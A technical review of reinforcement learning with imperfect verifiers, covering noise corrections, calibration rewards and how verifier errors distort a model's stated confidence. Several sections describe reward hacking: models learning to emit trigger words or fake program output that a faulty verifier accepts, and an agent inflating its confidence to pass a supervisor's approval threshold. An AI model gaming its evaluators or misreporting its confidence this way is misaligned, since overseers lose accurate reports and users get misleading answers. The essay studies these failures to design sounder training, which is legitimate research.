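Cai, Wang and colleagues propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). One, the backward method, uses both of the verifier's error rates to turn each verdict into an unbiased estimate of the true reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply this correction after the group normalisation to keep GRPO from cancelling it.

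Their forward method shares only its name and general aim with the forward correction of scores. That correction passes a stated probability through the error matrix, which requires both error rates. In RLVR the model gives an answer rather than a probability, so the forward method instead changes the weight of each answer in the gradient, and it needs only the false-negative rate.

To see how one rate can be enough, give each accepted answer a weight of e1 and each rejected answer a weight of −(1 − e1). A right answer then has an average weight of

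(1 − e1)·e1 − e1·(1 − e1) = 0

and a wrong answer has an average weight of

e0·e1 − (1 − e0)(1 − e1) = −J

Right answers therefore get an average weight of zero and wrong ones get a negative average weight, so training makes wrong answers less likely. The false-positive rate affects only the size of this effect. With e1 = 0.2, the weight is 0.2 for accepted answers and −0.8 for rejected ones.

These weights are the usual rewards of 1 and 0 with 0.8 subtracted from each. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, because a model can't make all its answers more likely at once. So with random errors, the average step points in the same direction as it would without correction. The weights can still matter in practice, because they change how much individual steps vary and how strongly the model reacts to each kind of verdict. Cai and colleagues found that both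 methods improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward method learned faster and was more stable under heavy noise.

Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier's false rejections depended on the format of the answer, the forward method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. Constant weights treat rejected answers the same regardless of format, so debiasing alone doesn't explain this gain. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

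The false-negative rate, e1, can change as a model improves, so Cai and colleagues estimate it during training. A small language model rechecks about 10% of the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and a recheck of 60 rejections finds six correct answers. That suggests about 60 of the 600 rejections were false. If nearly all the accepted answers are correct, e1 is about 60/460, or 13%. The estimate depends on the small model's accuracy, and it can't reveal false positives because the small model doesn't recheck accepted answers.

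Another option is to recheck every rejection, which corrects individual verdicts instead of an average. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, which does this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

### Preferences with flipped labels

Developers can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. DPO treats 1/(1 + e^−h) as the probability that a person will choose answer A over answer B, where h is a constant times the amount by which training has raised the log probability of A relative to that of B. It applies the log penalty to this forecast, so the corrections for scores carry over unchanged.

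Suppose 90% of people prefer A, but one label in ten is flipped at random, so only 82% of the recorded labels favor A. Robust DPO uses the backward correction, and the forecast that minimizes its expected loss is 90%. Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, which treats each recorded choice as only 90% certain. The forecast that minimizes its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 75.6%, which is further from the true 90% than the unadjusted 82%.

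Smoothing can still be safer when each pair has only one label. A model that memorises labels can lower the backward log penalty without limit, but the smoothed penalty is lowest at a forecast of 90% for the recorded choice. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, all three versions favour the answer most people prefer.

Neither adjustment helps if people consistently choose the wrong answer, and errors that depend on the answers can also make more elaborate methods fail. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of reinforcement learning from preferences in which the chance of a wrong label depended on features of the options. In some settings, these errors made a leading noise-robust method perform much worse, and a method with no explicit correction often did better.

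### When the errors belong to particular questions

Zhu and Kang tested the forward method of Cai and colleagues using the true noise rates, which a trainer would not normally know, on data where half the answer keys were the model's own mistakes. Neither this method nor four other variants designed to make training more stable consistently improved on ordinary GRPO. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. On the real errors in the BIRD database questions, the forward method again brought no consistent gain, and with one large model it did significantly worse than GRPO.

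The failure makes sense because the correction uses an average rate for the whole data set. J is negative on a question with a wrong answer key, so a method that assumes J is positive everywhere will still push the model towards the wrong answer. The amount of harm depends on the model. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label influences training only if the model can produce answers that match it.

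A trainer who has found the questions with wrong answer keys can correct the keys, which is simpler than reversing the rewards on those questions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for such keys.

A more accurate verifier helps with other errors, though often less than its accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe xVerify, which was far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study they cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

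### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers make almost all their errors in one direction. For example, a program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance on answers from Qwen3-4B before training.

| Verifier and benchmark | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that it rejected |
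|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Constraint checks, ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model checking itself, OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The NOPO method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. The push against a rejected answer fades once the model gives it a much lower probability than the starting model did. NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of the group's answers that the verifier accepted. If the verifier accepted two of eight answers, each rejected answer gets a quarter of the full push, and if it accepted none, the model learns nothing from that group.

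The main results count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. Averaged over five benchmarks, NOPO raised the share of problems solved from 46.9% to 52.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 44.9% to 52.1% for Qwen3-8B. GRPO reached 48.9% and 48.3%, and the best other method reached 50.7% and 48.8%. This measure favors a method that keeps a model's answers varied, so these figures don't show how much a user who asks only once would gain.

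Ignoring accepted answers doesn't stop training from favouring false positives. When a model gives less probability to rejected answers, some of that probability goes to wrong answers that pass the tests. With e1 = 0, the forward weights described above are 0 for accepted answers and −1 for rejected ones, which on average gives the same training step as rewarding acceptance. NOPO's advantage must therefore come from how it fades and scales the penalty on rejected answers, or from less variable steps. It also depends on rejections being reliable, whereas rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers.

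## Does a reward for calibrated confidence stay honest when the verifier errs?

A reward for correct answers alone gives a model no incentive to report its confidence accurately. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training on mathematics.

Damani and colleagues, who subtract a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With a confidence r and a verdict z of 1 or 0, the reward is

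z − (r − z)²

An accepted answer earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a rejected one earns −r². A model trained on this reward again has to forecast the verdict, so verifier errors can distort its confidence as well as its choice of answer.

### One reward for two tasks

Suppose the verifier is perfect and an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is then

p² − (r − p)²

The confidence r affects only the second term, which is zero when r = p. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², which increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

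Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier penalty alone, an honest model's expected loss is p(1 − p), but it can avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers, with perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

The weight of the calibration penalty relative to the correctness reward also matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer earns more. With the log penalty, the threshold is about 65%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model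 with several such rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

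Training doesn't always lead models to use this loophole. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy by almost nothing on one of the mathematics datasets, and accuracy on HotpotQA was still 59.5% with Damani and colleagues' own log version.

RLCR also improved calibration beyond HotpotQA. On three mathematics benchmarks, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for correctness-only training. On six datasets unlike the HotpotQA training data, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.40 before any training. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, compared with 0.03 under RLCR, so most of the improvement came from the reward. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the HotpotQA error by less, from 0.36 to 0.23.

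### What a noisy verdict changes

If the verifier accepts an answer with probability q, the same algebra gives an expected reward of

q² − (r − q)²

The model now maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q, which gives an expected reward of q². With random errors, q is e0 + J·p. As long as J is positive, q² rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right still has the highest expected reward. But with e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, the model should state 0.73 for an answer that has a 90% chance of being right. It should never state more than 0.8, so a company that sends every answer with a confidence below 0.8 to a human reviewer would send practically all of them.

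Damani and colleagues prove their theorem for any yes-or-no correctness signal, so it still holds when the verifier's verdict is noisy. In that case, it guarantees an honest forecast of the verdict, not of whether the answer is correct.

The direction of the distortion depends on the verifier. The table shows the formula's results for three verifiers, using error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected and assuming the errors are random.

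| Verifier | Best confidence, true chance 0.9 | True chance 0.5 | True chance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Language model as judge | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The rule-based checker and the reward model make the model underconfident at all three levels. The language-model judge accepts a third of wrong answers, so it makes the model overconfident on hard questions, where a reader most needs a warning.

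In practice, verifier error rates also vary by subject. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept an average of 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right in both subjects and the checkers accept no wrong answers. The model then maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence between 0.77 and 0.84 in mathematics and between 0.32 and 0.52 in science. A single formula for converting reported confidence into the chance of being right will therefore be wrong for at least one of the subjects.

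### When the verifier favours the worse answer

Error rates can also differ between two answers to the same question. A checker may often reject an answer in unusual notation, for example, and one audit in Gupta and Joshi's review found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. Suppose a model can choose between these two answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
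|---|---|---|
| True chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| False-negative rate | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of acceptance, and best confidence | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Expected reward | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The model earns the highest expected reward by giving answer B, which is probably wrong, and stating 56% confidence in it. J is 0.65 for both answers, so a developer who checked only J would miss the problem. A reward for correctness alone would also favour B, because the verifier accepts it more often. The confidence term doesn't cause the wrong choice, but it doesn't prevent it either, and the user also gets a misleading confidence figure.

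### Calibration measured by the same verifier

A developer who tests calibration with the training verifier won't notice this. The verifier accepts 73% of the answers to which the model gives a confidence of 0.73, so the measured calibration error is zero even though 90% of those answers are right.

Damani and colleagues used the same exact text match to train and test on HotpotQA, so the calibration error of 0.03 measures how well the model predicts whether its answers will pass that check. Their mathematics results are better evidence about real correctness, because they trained only on problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. They chose those problems after finding that verifier noise could make training unstable. On four of the six unfamiliar datasets, a language model judged the answers. The calibration error there was higher than on HotpotQA, but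 both the questions and the evaluator had changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Switching to another evaluator helps only if its errors are unrelated to the model's confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of estimating a model's confidence using seven checks of correctness, and the ranking changed with the check. Some checks that compare wording favour short answers, and so do some confidence estimates, so those estimates scored too well under those checks. Answer length alone did well as a confidence estimate under several of these checks but came last when language models judged the answers. The judges also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

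Santilli and colleagues prove that random errors don't systematically favour any confidence estimate, but errors correlated with the estimates do. Training on a verifier's verdicts creates such a correlation whenever the model can predict the verifier's mistakes.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) suggests a quick check for labels written by a language model: relabel a sample independently, drop the items where the labels disagree, and see whether the calibration error changes. This can't reveal mistakes that both labellers make. Dropping items may also remove the hardest cases, so having a person settle the disagreements would be safer.

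### Correcting the confidence reward

A trainer who knows the error rates can correct this reward in either of the two ways used for forecasts. Because z is always 0 or 1, the reward can also be written as

2rz − r²

The backward correction replaces z in this version with (z − e0)/J. In the running example, this equals 1.286 for an accepted answer and −0.143 for a rejected one. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is then 1.50 for an accepted answer and −1.07 for a rejected one. It averages 0.99 for right answers and −0.81 for wrong ones, the same as the rewards from a perfect verifier.

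The result depends on which version of the formula the trainer corrects. Substituting 1.286 and −0.143 for z in z − (r − z)² would still make honest confidence optimal, but the expected reward for honest confidence would become p² − p/7 minus a constant. Any answer with less than a one-in-seven chance of being right would then earn less on average than a deliberately wrong one.

The forward correction converts the stated confidence before applying the penalty:

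z − (e0 + J·r − z)²

The best confidence is again p, but the expected reward is still q², so the correction doesn't change which answer earns most. This is harmless when errors are random, but in the example of answers A and B, the forward correction would still favour B even if the trainer knew each answer's error rates. The backward correction with those rates would give expected rewards of 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so the model would correctly choose A. If the trainer used the average rates instead, 0.175 in each direction, the model would do best to choose B and state a confidence of 0.59, which is slightly worse than with no correction.

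*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a probability from a calibrated judge. With the formula 2rz − r², honesty is optimal if the judge's probability is right on average for each answer the model might give. Calibration over the whole data set isn't enough, because a judge can score fluent answers too high and clumsy ones too low and still be right on average.

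### A distortion from the training method

Even when outcomes are recorded accurately, training can produce dishonest confidence if it divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes, using the log score as the reward. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed every report to the nearest end of the scale, 0.01 or 0.99. The calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene experiments, the error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same either way.

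The Brier penalty shows why this happens. Suppose all the reports in a group are close to r and the method scores them against the same outcome. A small increase in a report improves its score in proportion to 1 − r if the outcome is "yes", and worsens it in proportion to r if the outcome is "no". The standard deviation of the group's scores scales the same way in each case, so dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equally large. Training then keeps raising the reports as long as "yes" is more likely than "no", whatever the exact probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) found the same drift towards extreme forecasts in a larger model trained to predict events, under both the Brier and log scores.

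Damani and colleagues left out the division, as did Tan and colleagues. In RLVR each answer gets its own verdict, so the distortion may take a different form. Where the distortion does push confidence towards 0 or 1, it could partly hide how a noisy verifier pulls confidence towards the middle.

### Better training towards the same target

Much recent work improves how models learn to state confidence without changing what they learn to predict. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on the average Brier penalty over all the confidence levels it might state, weighted by the probability it gives to each. This cut Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, and from 0.28 to 0.11 on average across five datasets. They prove that the best model under this penalty always states the available level closest to its true chance of being right. If a noisy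 verifier supplies the labels, the best model instead states the level closest to the chance that the verifier accepts its answer.

Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards that punish overconfidence more or less than underconfidence, and the trained models' confidence tended to shift in the expected direction. Reporting q is still optimal under every strictly proper reward in this range, so choosing a different one can't remove the verifier's distortion. The paper lists evaluation noise that "may seep into confidence estimates" as a limitation but doesn't test it.

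Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, reward the answer and the confidence separately, applying each reward to its own part of the text. Their results were comparable to RLCR's. This keeps the two rewards from interfering with each other, but the confidence is still trained on the same verdicts.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, observe that models tend to use only a few different numbers when they write out their confidence. Their method, CREDO, instead calculates confidence from the relative probability of two reserved words, which an optimiser can adjust directly. When models trained on programming took mathematics tests, the calibration error was 0.12 with CREDO and 0.17 with RLCR.

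CREDO also makes the model learn more from answers whose verdict differs sharply from its confidence. This improved accuracy in Fan and colleagues' tests, but it could be risky with a noisy verifier. In the running example, the verifier rejects 27% of answers that have a 90% chance of being right, and two thirds of those rejections are mistakes. CREDO would give these mistakes extra weight.

### What nobody has tested

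No published experiment appears to have added known verifier errors to a confidence reward and then checked the model's confidence against a more accurate verifier. Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies describes none. The shift from 0.9 to 0.73 and the corrections follow from the mathematics, but both remain untested for RLCR.

*When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) comes close to testing whether stated confidence stays honest when the verifier errs. It trains models with several kinds of verifier noise, including errors that depend on confidence, but its noise results cover only accuracy and the risk among selected answers. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, models trained without the division learned the probability of the outcome they were scored on, which supports one step of the argument.

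The most direct evidence comes from ordinary supervised training. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) corrupted the labels of a model that chooses between options. With clean labels, the model's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% of labels wrong, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below. The calibration error was about the same with 10% of labels wrong (6.4%) as with clean labels (7.0%), so that measure alone would not have shown the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence. Each noise level had only one run. The wrong labels also affected both the training and a later adjustment of the model's confidence, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

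Researchers could test RLCR directly with a simple experiment on mathematics problems with numerical answers. During training, the verifier would randomly accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones, while the final check would use the original verdicts. If the derivation is correct, about 90% of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.73 will be right.

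## What happens when the report can influence the verdict?

In his 1956 work on scoring rules, McCarthy assumed that forecasters can't influence the event they predict (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). That assumption is safe for forecasts of rain, but it fails if a judge reads the report before giving a verdict and is more willing to accept an answer stated with 95% confidence than the same answer stated with 60%.

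### A forecast that moves its own target

Suppose a model's answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, and the chance that a judge accepts it rises slightly with the model's stated confidence r:

q(r) = b + k·r

with b = 0.7 and k = 0.1. The expected Brier penalty is

(r − q(r))² + q(r)(1 − q(r))

When an evaluator ignores the report, the second term, the variance of the verdict, is a constant and only the squared gap matters. Here a higher report also makes acceptance more likely, and above 1/2 a likelier verdict is a more predictable one. Setting the derivative of the whole penalty to zero gives the best report:

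r = (b − k/2)/(1 − 2k)

which is 0.8125 in this example.

| Report | Chance of acceptance | Squared gap | Variance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700, the truth | 0.770 | 0.0049 | 0.1771 | 0.1820 |
| 0.778, self-consistent | 0.778 | 0 | 0.1728 | 0.1728 |
| 0.8125, the best report | 0.781 | 0.0010 | 0.1709 | 0.1719 |

The self-consistent report, b/(1 − k), equals the chance of acceptance that it produces. The best report is farther from 1/2, because a small gap between the report and the resulting chance of acceptance lowers the expected score by less than the more predictable verdict raises it. At the best report, this gap is k(r − 1/2), so it grows with the judge's susceptibility, k, and with the report's distance from 1/2.

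If k is above 1/2, the formula gives the report with the highest expected penalty, and the model should report 0 or 1. With b = 0.3 and k = 0.6, the self-consistent report, 0.75, has an expected penalty of 0.19. A report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.10 because it raises the chance of acceptance to 0.9.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) derives an equivalent formula for events that drift towards the forecast, such as inflation that rises because people expect it to. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that under mild conditions the best report is almost never self-consistent under any smooth strictly proper rule, not only the Brier penalty. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can bring the best report as close to a self-consistent one as the scorer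 likes, but it rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this for every kind of influence.

Training can also stop at the self-consistent report. Suppose developers repeatedly collect verdicts on a model's reports and fit the model to those verdicts. If the reports start at 0.70, they move to 0.77, then 0.777, and settle at 0.778, because each round of fitting treats the verdicts as fixed. Reinforcement learning scores each report against the verdict it produced, so it takes the report's influence into account and favours 0.8125.

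Boeken and colleagues show how to remove the incentive to make verdicts predictable. If two independent verdicts, z₁ and z₂, are available for the same report, the penalty

(r − z₁)(r − z₂)

averages exactly the squared gap, so the best report is 0.778. They tested estimates of this kind on synthetic data. The result is an honest forecast of what the judge will say after reading it, which is still higher than the answer's 0.7 chance of being right.

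### Why a fixed error matrix can't undo it

The corrections for known error rates assume that those rates stay the same whatever the model reports. Suppose a trainer measures e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2 on answers whose honest confidence is 0.8. The judge accepts such an answer with probability 0.66, and the backward correction turns that into the right average. But if the model reports a different confidence r, the chance of acceptance becomes 0.66 + 0.1(r − 0.8), and the measured error rates no longer hold. The correction also divides the report's influence by J = 0.7, which raises the effective k from 0.1 to 0.143 and makes the best report 0.86 instead of 0.8.

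Using a separate judge error rate for each confidence level would, in theory, make honesty optimal again, but the trainer would have to check many answers at each level to estimate those rates. The judge may also respond to tone, length or layout, which a language model can vary, so error rates by confidence would still miss much of the model's influence on the verdict.

### Evaluators who reward confidence

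*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached random confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently gave higher ratings to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

People seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined human preference data used to train reward models and found that annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, but had no preference for emphatically certain ones. A reward model trained on such data showed a much stronger pattern, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. A model trained on those scores would learn to leave out expressions of doubt. Readers would probably take the resulting plain answers as confident, since people in the same study relied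 on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

Later work found similar effects. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language it tested. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified* (2025), language models gave confident job-interview answers an average rating of 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61. Attempts to remove this bias reduced it on average, but some models kept it or became more biased.

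A judge that can check facts can still be swayed by suggestion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that used its own tools to confirm that a database task had succeeded, but still marked the run as a failure because it had been given a false expert opinion beforehand. The example shows that evidence may not protect a judge from outside claims, but not that models learn to make such claims, since the opinion didn't come from the model under evaluation.

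### When approval is worth something

A confidence report can also earn a reward of its own, even if the evaluator records every outcome correctly. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an AI agent that states its confidence before acting and may act only if a supervisor approves. Its payoff is

w_C × (proper score for r) + w_A × (chance of approval at r) × R

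where R is the value of the task, and the weights w_C and w_A say how much the agent gains from calibration and from approval. If the supervisor approves reports of 0.8 or more, an agent with a lower true probability p gains by reporting 0.8 whenever

w_A·R > w_C·(0.8 − p)²

If approval is worth 0.04 on the scale of the Brier penalty, the agent reports 0.8 whenever its honest confidence is between 0.6 and 0.8.

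The trilemma is that an agent can't always choose the most valuable action, report its confidence honestly and get approval. This follows almost directly from the assumption that some of the most valuable actions have a chance of success below the supervisor's threshold. An honest report on those actions leads to a refusal, which is what the supervisor wants, so giving up full autonomy may be no loss. The inflation formula is more useful because it shows how large a reward for approval a proper score can withstand.

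That formula assumes that the agent knows its exact chance of success and that R is never negative. If the penalty for failed actions were large enough to make R negative for risky tasks, the agent would prefer a refusal and have no reason to inflate its confidence.

The impossibility result also depends on defining honesty as giving the right probability for each task. It no longer holds under the usual definition of calibration, as Lovén and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent has a 0.95 chance of success on half its tasks and 0.70 on the rest. It can report its average success rate, 0.825, every time, pass a standard calibration test and always get approval, although the supervisor can't learn from its reports which tasks are risky.

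Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions with best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The results agreed with the theory in three families of models. This is good evidence about selection, but it doesn't show how much an agent would inflate its confidence after ordinary training. Inflation is also slow to detect. By their bound, about 2,400 outcomes are enough to detect confidence that is five points too high, with a 5% chance of error in either direction.

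### Why one false positive stalled learning and another destroyed it

In reinforcement learning, the report is the model's whole answer, and the model can learn to write whatever triggers a verifier's mistakes. Egashira and colleagues studied this in a controlled experiment, with the same decimal sums they used to study random errors. They programmed the verifier to accept any answer that contained a chosen word, whether or not the sum was right.

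Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect verifier, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". The models got about a fifth of the sums right before training, so those trained with the "python" verifier lost nearly all of the ability they started with.

After "Certainly", the model wrote out the same working as before. But to produce "python", it learned to write something that looked like a computer program and make up its output, so it stopped doing the arithmetic. In both cases the verifier ended up accepting nearly everything, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from.

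Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. A trigger that appears in one right and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

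When the experiment was repeated with many short phrases, those that were common before training usually led to a plateau if their conditional advantage was positive and to collapse if it was negative. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared before they could do harm, but rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could still spread along with correct answers.

The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right number, training reached a plateau. When it accepted only those on one side of the right number, it made fewer mistakes at first, but final accuracy was lower, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low. When it rejected every right answer written in English, the false-negative rate started near 1. This only delayed training, because the models found ways of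 answering that the verifier would accept. Rad and colleagues' theory can't predict these outcomes from the initial J, because J changes as the model changes its answers.

### Natural judges

These triggers were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with judges that nobody had sabotaged. In one study, five of ten training runs on competition mathematics collapsed after the model found answers that the judge wrongly accepted. The other five runs used the same judge, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

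In another study, language models graded medical answers against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. This is a reason to use a better judge. However, other judges still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of the prompts, which suggests that the criteria were incomplete.

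Models don't exploit every false positive. When incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs, the training reward was 8.4 points too high, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. The model apparently had no reliable way of producing wrong programs that would pass the tests.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding answers that reach the right result by guessing or skipping steps sped up early training but limited later progress. They therefore penalised such answers, using a second model to find mistakes in the reasoning. This improved accuracy and stability across several kinds of task, but a trained model might learn to influence the second evaluator too.

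### Trusted checks on a share of cases

In the example at the start of this section, checking a random fifth of the answers and replacing the judge's verdict on them with the truth lowers the best report from 0.81 to 0.79. Checking half lowers it to 0.75. It works better to score confidence only on the checked answers. This slows learning, but the best report is then 0.70 however few answers are checked, provided the model can't predict or influence which ones.

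Chan instead adds an audit penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the true probability. A larger penalty brings the best report closer to the truth, but no finite penalty makes it exactly honest, except in special cases such as a probability of 0.5. Chan supports the proposal with formulas and numerical calculations, and assumes that an auditor can tell how far a report is from the true probability.

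Egashira and colleagues tested trusted checks in training, again on decimal sums. With a perfect verifier on one step in ten, the models that had plateaued were only delayed. In the case where training had collapsed, this wasn't enough, and preventing collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and so gave no training signal, which meant all further progress came from the trusted steps. Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten may be practical where correct answers are easy to confirm, but needing it on every second step removes much of the reason for having an easier, less reliable verifier.

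### Retesting the verifier on current answers

A verifier may become less accurate as the model it checks changes during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Although that comparison used separate models rather than one model in training, it gives trainers good reason to measure both of the verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of a run, as Gupta and Joshi recommend.

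Retesting is more useful if it leads to repairs. In one study, researchers retrained a judge on examples of answers it had wrongly accepted. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses seen with the original judges on two datasets disappeared. But a new search found other answers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The study tested only one pairing of model and judge, so it is unclear how long such a repair would last against a stronger model.

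### Hiding the confidence from the evaluator

If the evaluator never sees the stated confidence, it can't influence the verdict, and k is zero. Leng and colleagues tried this with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, removing the confidence from each answer before the reward model scored it. The table shows the calibration error of Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first.

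| Test | Confidence shown to the reward model | Confidence hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 49.5% | 33.2% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 89.5% | 80.3% |

Hiding the number wasn't the only change. The method also adjusts the reward to

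R + 2(R − average)(r − 0.5)

where R is the reward model's score for the answer alone and the average is a running average of past scores. The comparison can't separate the two effects. The adjustment isn't a proper score either, because it is a straight line in r. The best report is 1 for any answer that scores above average and 0 for any answer below it, so a more thorough optimiser might make the calibration worse again.

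A safer design would hide the model's stated confidence from the evaluator and score that confidence with a Brier penalty. RLCR already does this when its verifier is an exact text match, which compares only the final answer with the answer key. A judge that reads the rest of the response can still infer confidence from its wording, so the trainer would also have to remove those cues or show the judge only the final answer.
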